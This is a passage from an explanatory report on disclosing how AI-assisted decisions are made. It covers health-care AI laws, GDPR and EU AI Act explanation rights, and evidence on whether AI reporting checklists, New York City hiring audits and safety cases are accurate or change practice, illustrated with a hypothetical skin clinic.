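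The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) is narrower. Since January 2025, it has applied to providers that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. These messages must carry a prominent disclaimer, according to Dark Daily's *Certain States Develop Their Own AI Regulations for Clinical Communications*. A message is exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it, so the law mostly doesn't cover AI-assisted decisions. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, according to Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

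States have been strictest about mental health. Maine's April 2026 law bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions and requires patients' consent for some of the uses it allows (Holland & Knight, 2026). Illinois, Nevada and Utah have also passed laws on AI in mental or behavioural health, according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*.

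### Rights to an explanation in the EU

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation as well as a notice. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the resulting ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It might, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. Providing the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

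A customer who learns that an old address counted against her can correct it, but she may still want to know why addresses should count at all. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that people need a justification for the decision more than a technical explanation of the algorithm. The ruling helps people find mistakes more than it helps them judge whether the criteria are fair.

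The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also leave a large gap because they cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means. This is one reason many scholars doubt the rules' value, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The earlier *SCHUFA* ruling narrowed the gap. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

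The interaction protocol can therefore affect people's legal rights as well as the error rate. A benefits office whose officials form their own view before seeing the AI's output can argue that a person made the decision. This would be harder to argue for an office that accepted all of the last 2,000 outputs. A claimant may need the override log to show how often officials reject the AI's outputs, and the GDPR gives him no obvious right to see it.

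Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap, because it also applies when a person makes the decision. It lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). They can ask only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

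| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including some scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems, even if a person decides |
| Who explains | The body responsible for processing the data | The deployer |
| What the person learns | Which personal data the system used, and how | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
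| What the person can do next | Ask for human review, give their view and contest the decision | Complain to a market surveillance authority or use other laws |
| When it applies | Now | Probably from December 2027 in practice |

The GDPR provides stronger remedies than Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives only a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the GDPR rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Because Article 86 lacks these, BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, wants explanations detailed enough to support a complaint, for instance by showing whether human oversight was effective (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). BEUC also wants deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one.

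AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it applies only where the GDPR's right does not, and only to high-risk systems. This is a fair point about fully automated decisions, but Article 86 matters more for AI-assisted ones, because the GDPR's right often doesn't cover them and because an honest explanation of the AI's role would have to describe at least part of the protocol.

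It is unclear when people can start using the Article 86 right. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the July changes left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no later date of its own. But the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Until then, a deployer could argue that no system is high-risk and so nobody can use the right.

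The skin clinic's patients would probably get little from either law. The GDPR's right to an explanation would not apply while dermatologists really make the decisions, and Article 86 does not cover AI that is high-risk only as a medical device. That group includes most diagnostic software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Emergency triage systems are an exception because Annex III lists them, although RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that some may also count as medical devices. A patient could request a copy of her personal data, which would probably include the AI's result, but neither law would entitle her to the clinic's error counts.

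### Reasons to withhold information

Companies most often object to disclosure by citing trade secrets. The GDPR gives trade secrets some protection, as *The explanation dialogues* (2025) notes, but the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* limits it. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

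A vendor may have a good claim to keep its training data or model design secret, but it has a much weaker claim to secrecy over the skin clinic's protocol and error counts, because the clinic produced them itself. If the vendor tries to forbid their publication by contract, the clinic should refuse that term.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold some results. If the clinic publishes that 35 of 200 decisions about patients with darker skin were wrong, and 34 of 198 for those under 80, anyone can work out that one of the two patients aged 80 or over got a wrong decision. In a small town, people may know who those two patients are. The clinic could merge groups of fewer than ten patients before publishing. This might hide poor results for a small group, so a regulator should see the unmerged figures and combine them with those from other clinics.

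Some people would also use the information to game the system. If a benefits office reveals that it marks claims with more than £500 of travel costs as doubtful, some claimants will report £499. Yet the Court suggested giving people this kind of detail. The office could tell a claimant that his travel costs counted against him, without publishing the threshold, and ask everyone for receipts. Gaming is less worrying when people can improve their result only by doing something desirable, such as paying off a debt. It hardly arises in the skin clinic, where patients want the right diagnosis.

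Security can justify delaying public disclosure. If a hiring program gives higher scores to CVs with certain hidden text, its vendor should warn employers immediately so they can check for it, and tell the public after repairing the flaw.

Layered access deals with most of these problems. The clinic keeps one record, each reader sees the parts they need, and a regulator or court can see everything. This takes less work than writing five documents, and the summaries are less likely to contradict the full record if each shows the same date and model version.

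The weakness of layered access is that patients depend on others to read the parts of the record they cannot see. If no regulator opens the full record, the clinic could publish a flattering summary for years. An outside auditor could check a sample of cases each year and publish a short statement on whether the summary is accurate. A small clinic might share an auditor with nearby clinics.

### Items by reader

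"Own case" in the table means that people see only the information about decisions that concern them or that they helped to make.

| Item | Affected person | Front-line user | Manager | Regulator or auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI and who is responsible | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Interaction protocol | Summary | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| First judgment, AI output and final decision | Own case | Own case | Totals | Full | No |
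| Personal data that the AI used | Own case | Own case | List of data types | Full | List of data types |
| Known failures and when to set the AI aside | Summary | Full | Full | Full | Summary, with security flaws added after repair |
| Error counts for person, AI and both together | Summary | Summary | Full | Full | Full |
| Error rates after agreement and disagreement | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
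| Results by subgroup | Own group, if large enough | Full | Full | Full | Groups of ten or more |
| Interaction cost and λ | No | No | Full | Full | Summary |
| Training data and model design | No | Summary | Summary | Full | Summary |
| Monitoring results | No | Current alarms | Full | Full | Yearly summary |
| Updates | Any that affected their case | Notice with examples | Full | Full | Dates and main changes |
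| Incident reports | Own case | Lessons for practice | Full | Full | Yearly count |
| How to question or contest a decision | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

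## Do checklists get filled in, and do they change practice?

The skin clinic's record could be useless even if the clinic decides exactly who sees each item. Suppose the form has the entry "quarterly audit: yes". This shows only that somebody filled in the form. If the clinic stopped auditing in March, the entry is wrong. The entry is accurate if the audits still take place, but they don't help patients if nobody has ever acted on one.

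Most research on AI checklists counts completed items. A few studies test whether the entries are accurate, and hardly any examine whether the record changed anyone's decision.

### Trial reports

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI. The median trial satisfied 90% of the items, but most of those items come from the older checklist for trials of any kind. Only 20% of the trials reported which version of the algorithm they used, so a hospital buying a tested product would often not know whether it was getting the same version.

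*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 74 newer reports, of which 23% fully reported the AI's version. The two reviews differ widely on other items. Martindale and colleagues put adherence to the item on how people handled the AI's input at 97%, while Ko and colleagues put it at 34%.

Some of that difference comes from how the items were scored. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it was reported or did not apply. Ko and colleagues split each item into questions and gave credit only if the report answered all of them. When they gave partial credit instead, the figure rose from 34% to 69%. Adherence figures are therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rules.

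All 23 reports on AI for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with six of 38 on AI for patients and other laypeople.

Reports that cite a guideline tend to be more complete. In the 2024 review, the ten trials that cited CONSORT-AI satisfied a median of 96% of items, against 84% for the 41 that cited no guideline. In the 2026 review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI reported 64% of the applicable items in full, against 47% for the rest. But careful researchers are probably more likely both to cite a guideline and to report well, so the guideline may explain only part of the difference. Citing CONSORT-AI also made no clear difference to whether reports gave the AI system's version.

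Comparing papers from before and after a guideline avoids some of this problem. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* makes this comparison for a guideline on prediction models, using 522 abstracts in orthopaedic surgery. No abstract from either period met all four criteria examined. The share that gave both the number of participants and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

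DECIDE-AI covers users in the most detail of the guidelines, but has the weakest results. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, against it. On average, the studies reported 85% of the generic items and 30% of the AI-specific ones. None described how the researchers familiarised users with the system, how closely users followed the intended procedure, or how usable they found the system.

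None of the 19 cited DECIDE-AI either, and many could not have done so. Nine came out before the guideline was published in May 2022, and nine after that month. Based on the scores listed by Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues, the earlier nine average 8.2 out of 28 on the AI-specific part and the later nine 8.4. Researchers had probably finished much of the later work before they could have read the guideline, so the scores are more a baseline than a test of DECIDE-AI's effect. The reviewers also used patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation, so some of the studies may have had no clinician using the AI and therefore no clinician training to describe.

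### One vendor's documents

A buyer is more likely to rely on a product's documents than on a journal article. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 distinct items. They checked this list against the documents that Epic, the health records vendor, supplied in 2021 with 12 widely used models. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it.

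This evidence is old, covers one company, and predates the US rules requiring source attributes. Nobody had asked Epic to satisfy 15 guidelines at once. The omissions are more informative than the 39% figure. All 12 documents explained how clinicians should use the model and gave its score on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, but none gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty for its performance. Fewer than one in ten covered items such as when to stop using the model or how to monitor its predictions.

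The performance scores entered in a checklist can also mislead readers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* compares Epic's documented scores with the results of outside tests of several models besides the sepsis alert.

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside tests, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
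| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration entry agrees well with outside tests. The end-of-life entry may be less inflated than it looks, because two of its three outside tests covered only cancer patients. The third, on people aged 65 or over, gave 0.82. Epic may have reported its own tests faithfully in every case, but a hospital would still be wrong to expect the same performance on its own wards. Each entry therefore needs to include the patients and place its figure came from.

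### New York City's hiring audits

New York City went further than any of these guidelines by making the record public and compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, but the law does not prohibit using a tool that performs badly in the audit.

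The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. By a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people had reached. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. The paper's term for this is "null compliance".

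Two employers could thus use the same software but have different duties because they give its score slightly different weight. This is a poor basis for exempting people from reporting on an AI-assisted decision, because an applicant would want to know how much weight staff give the output.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that did exist. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Their findings on accuracy are worse than the low numbers:

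- Auditors can pool data from several employers, so an employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.
- In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.
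- Some employers or auditors replaced last year's audit with this year's at the same web address, which erased the old one.

Missing data could also change the results. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose 20 more applicants did not state their sex and all were women. If the tool advanced all 20, the women's impact ratio would be 1. If it rejected all 20, their selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, and their impact ratio would drop to 0.67. Under this second, deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

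The city's own checks missed many potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the state comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Enforcement relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve over the next few years.

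Even a perfectly enforced audit might not describe the hiring decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. It was meant to push employers towards fairer tools by letting applicants avoid biased employers, but applicants can hardly tell which employers to avoid when 95% of employers show them no audit.

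### Government registers

Checklists do at least get filled in when law or policy requires them. The UK's register of public-sector algorithms had only six records before central departments had to contribute. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 a year later, and OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports 125 by April 2026. A later, undated count by Tesseract Academy lists 136 records from 73 public bodies.

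By the end of 2025, the government had met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and any tools the departments had failed to identify. New York City's agencies also report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson said this year's number was the highest yet, which could reflect better reporting or more tools.

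Published disclosures can still be poor. Australian government bodies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many as hard to find or uninformative. In the US, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security has not met even the administration's minimal standards.

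Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of whether the UK's records improve public understanding and trust. The findings would be useful, but a register could increase trust in a benefits office without correcting any wrong refusals.

### What happened with surgical checklists

No study seems to have measured whether AI records lead to better decisions, so the best evidence comes from operating theatres. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

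In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. But the study had no control group, and staff knew researchers were watching.

Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes for three months before and three months after adoption in 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could be due to chance, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

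The Ontario result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, since the confidence interval for deaths includes a reduction in the odds of up to 20%. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial that also found a benefit. Surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

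The difference probably arises because staff can tick the boxes without doing the checks. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before incision. Teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks and never completed all of them, which a regulator could not have learned from the hospital's records alone.

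The comparison with surgery overstates how well AI records can prevent errors. A surgical team uses its checklist minutes before it could make a mistake, when somebody can still fetch missing antibiotics, but most items on an AI checklist are for a manager or regulator who reads them months later. The closest equivalent in the skin clinic is a step in the interaction protocol that makes a dermatologist enter her own judgment before she sees the AI's output. The surgical evidence therefore gives some reason to hope that a good protocol will prevent errors, but much less reason to expect that a form describing the protocol will.

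### An argument instead of a list

Some safety engineers would say that even a complete and accurate checklist can fail to show that a system is safe. The skin clinic could report 85 errors, a trained workforce and a quarterly audit without having to say whether 85 errors is acceptable or whether the audit would catch a serious problem in time. Readers have to judge both for themselves, which most won't do.

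An assurance case puts this burden on the deployer. It starts with a claim, such as "using the AI under the present protocol is acceptably safe for adults with a single lesion". The deployer breaks this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Part of the skin clinic's case might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Does it hold? |
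|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are safer than without the AI | The same dermatologists judged the same photographs before and after seeing its verdict | 120 errors before and 85 after, in 1,000 photographs | Not yet, because the totals do not separate missed melanomas from needless excisions |
| Patients with darker skin are at least as safe as without the AI | The same comparison, for this group | 30 errors before and 35 after, in 200 photographs | No |
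| The clinic would notice if errors became more common | An audit of random decisions triggers an alarm at 46 errors in 400 | After a rise from 8.5% to 10.5%, the alarm takes 11 months on average | Only if 11 months is soon enough |

A checklist could include all of these numbers, but writing the case makes it much harder to ignore what they imply. The clinic cannot claim on this evidence that the AI is safe for patients with darker skin, so it has to narrow the claim, change the protocol for that group or collect better data. It also has to decide how long a rise in errors may go unnoticed, whereas it could write "audits: quarterly" in a checklist without making that decision.

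Researchers at the University of York have done much of the work on such arguments. They developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw claims, reasoning and evidence as a connected diagram. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a case about a machine-learning component, from defining its safety requirements to deploying it.

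Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the York method to an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four hazardous scenarios and compared the AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions in past hospital records. The AI made fewer hazardous choices in three scenarios, with no clear difference in the fourth. The exercise also led to a change in the AI, because the researchers then retrained it with penalties for unsafe choices, which made it safer still. But they tested only the AI's recommendations, and a safety case for the skin clinic would also need evidence about its dermatologists.

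English hospitals already have to write similar documents. Two NHS standards cover health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The 2018 versions of both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations relies on both standards.

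### When a safety case goes wrong

A completed safety document can still miss serious dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

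Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a general weakness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They may do better if told to show that it is dangerous. The skin clinic's manager paid for the AI, so someone else would be better placed to judge the second row of the table. The clinic could ask a dermatologist who had no part in the purchase to write the strongest objection to each claim, and include these objections in the case.

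Checklists are also open to this bias, since a manager can fill one in with flattering figures. But a vague checklist looks incomplete, while a fluent argument with a diagram can persuade readers who never open the evidence.

The other obvious objection is the time a safety case takes. If it takes a dermatologist 60 hours, she could have assessed about 550 photographs instead, nearly three weeks' worth for the clinic. Haddon-Cave also complained of safety cases so long that nobody could find what mattered in them, and wanted them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. There seems to be no controlled trial showing that organisations with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar ones without, so supporters of safety cases can't claim better evidence than checklists have.

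The checklist and the argument are less opposed than the debate suggests, because the checklist supplies the argument's evidence and somebody still has to draw a conclusion from it. The skin clinic would get most of the benefit from one page of four or five claims, each citing an entry in the record. A hospital whose AI sets drug doses without a doctor's approval should write the full case.

### How long should the record be?

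Nobody has compared AI checklists of different lengths, so any recommended length is partly guesswork. The 220 items that Lu and colleagues collected are clearly too many. If it takes ten minutes to check that an entry is still true, checking 220 takes about 37 hours, more than the skin clinic spends on its quarterly audit. Checking fifty entries, roughly what Ferrario and colleagues' fourteen rows require, takes a little over eight hours, and checking twenty takes just over three. A clinic might check twenty entries every quarter, but it would probably check all 220 only once.

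How often an item appears in guidelines is a poor basis for deciding whether to cut it. Only 12 of the 220 items appeared in at least ten of the 15 guidelines, and nearly all of those 12 concern how developers built and tested the model. A checklist made only from them would leave out how well the person and the AI perform together.

It is safer to drop items that do not fit the system. None of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input. That CONSORT-AI item was meant for problems like blurred scans, but in nearly all of these trials the input was text that people typed during the trial. Only 27% of the reports gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers, and no CONSORT-AI item covers it. A short checklist has to change with the technology, or people will spend their time on items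 that no longer apply.

### Entries that somebody can check

A checklist's length matters less if its entries are easy to verify, and prose entries are too easy to read generously. Lu and colleagues' reviewers, all clinicians or informatics experts, agreed only 76% of the time on whether a document had reported an item or whether the item applied.

The Coalition for Health AI's draft has a better format, in which the reporter and reviewer each initial and date their entries and every answer links to a supporting document. The skin clinic's entries could look like this, with a number added.

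| Vague entry | Owner | Date | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff are fully trained" | A. Shah, senior dermatologist | 3 November 2026 | 4 of 4 dermatologists trained on the current version | Attendance list |
| "A second dermatologist confirms overrides" | J. Reid, imaging manager | 1 October 2026 | Staff skipped this step 9 times in 1,000 cases | Software log |
| "Performance is audited" | A. Shah, senior dermatologist | 12 October 2026 | 39 wrong decisions in 400 | Audit file with case numbers |

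The number should be a count with its total, not just a percentage. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some audits the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, which they could check only because the audits reported both numbers. The clinic should also keep old entries when it adds new ones, so that readers can see that the error count rose from 31 to 39.

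Checking can be quick. For example, a colleague could open the evidence for five of the record's 20 entries, chosen at random, each quarter. If five of the 20 are false, each quarter's check has an 81% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 25%, so it could easily go undetected for a year. The clinic should therefore check the most important entries, such as the error counts, every time.

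None of this guarantees that anybody will act on what they read. The clinic could find out whether people do by adding a line to each entry on what it did as a result, such as "sent all disagreements to a second dermatologist until January". After a few years, the items that had never led to any action would be the first candidates for removal. Some would still be worth keeping, such as the plan for days when the AI fails, which may go unread for years but which staff will need when a failure happens.
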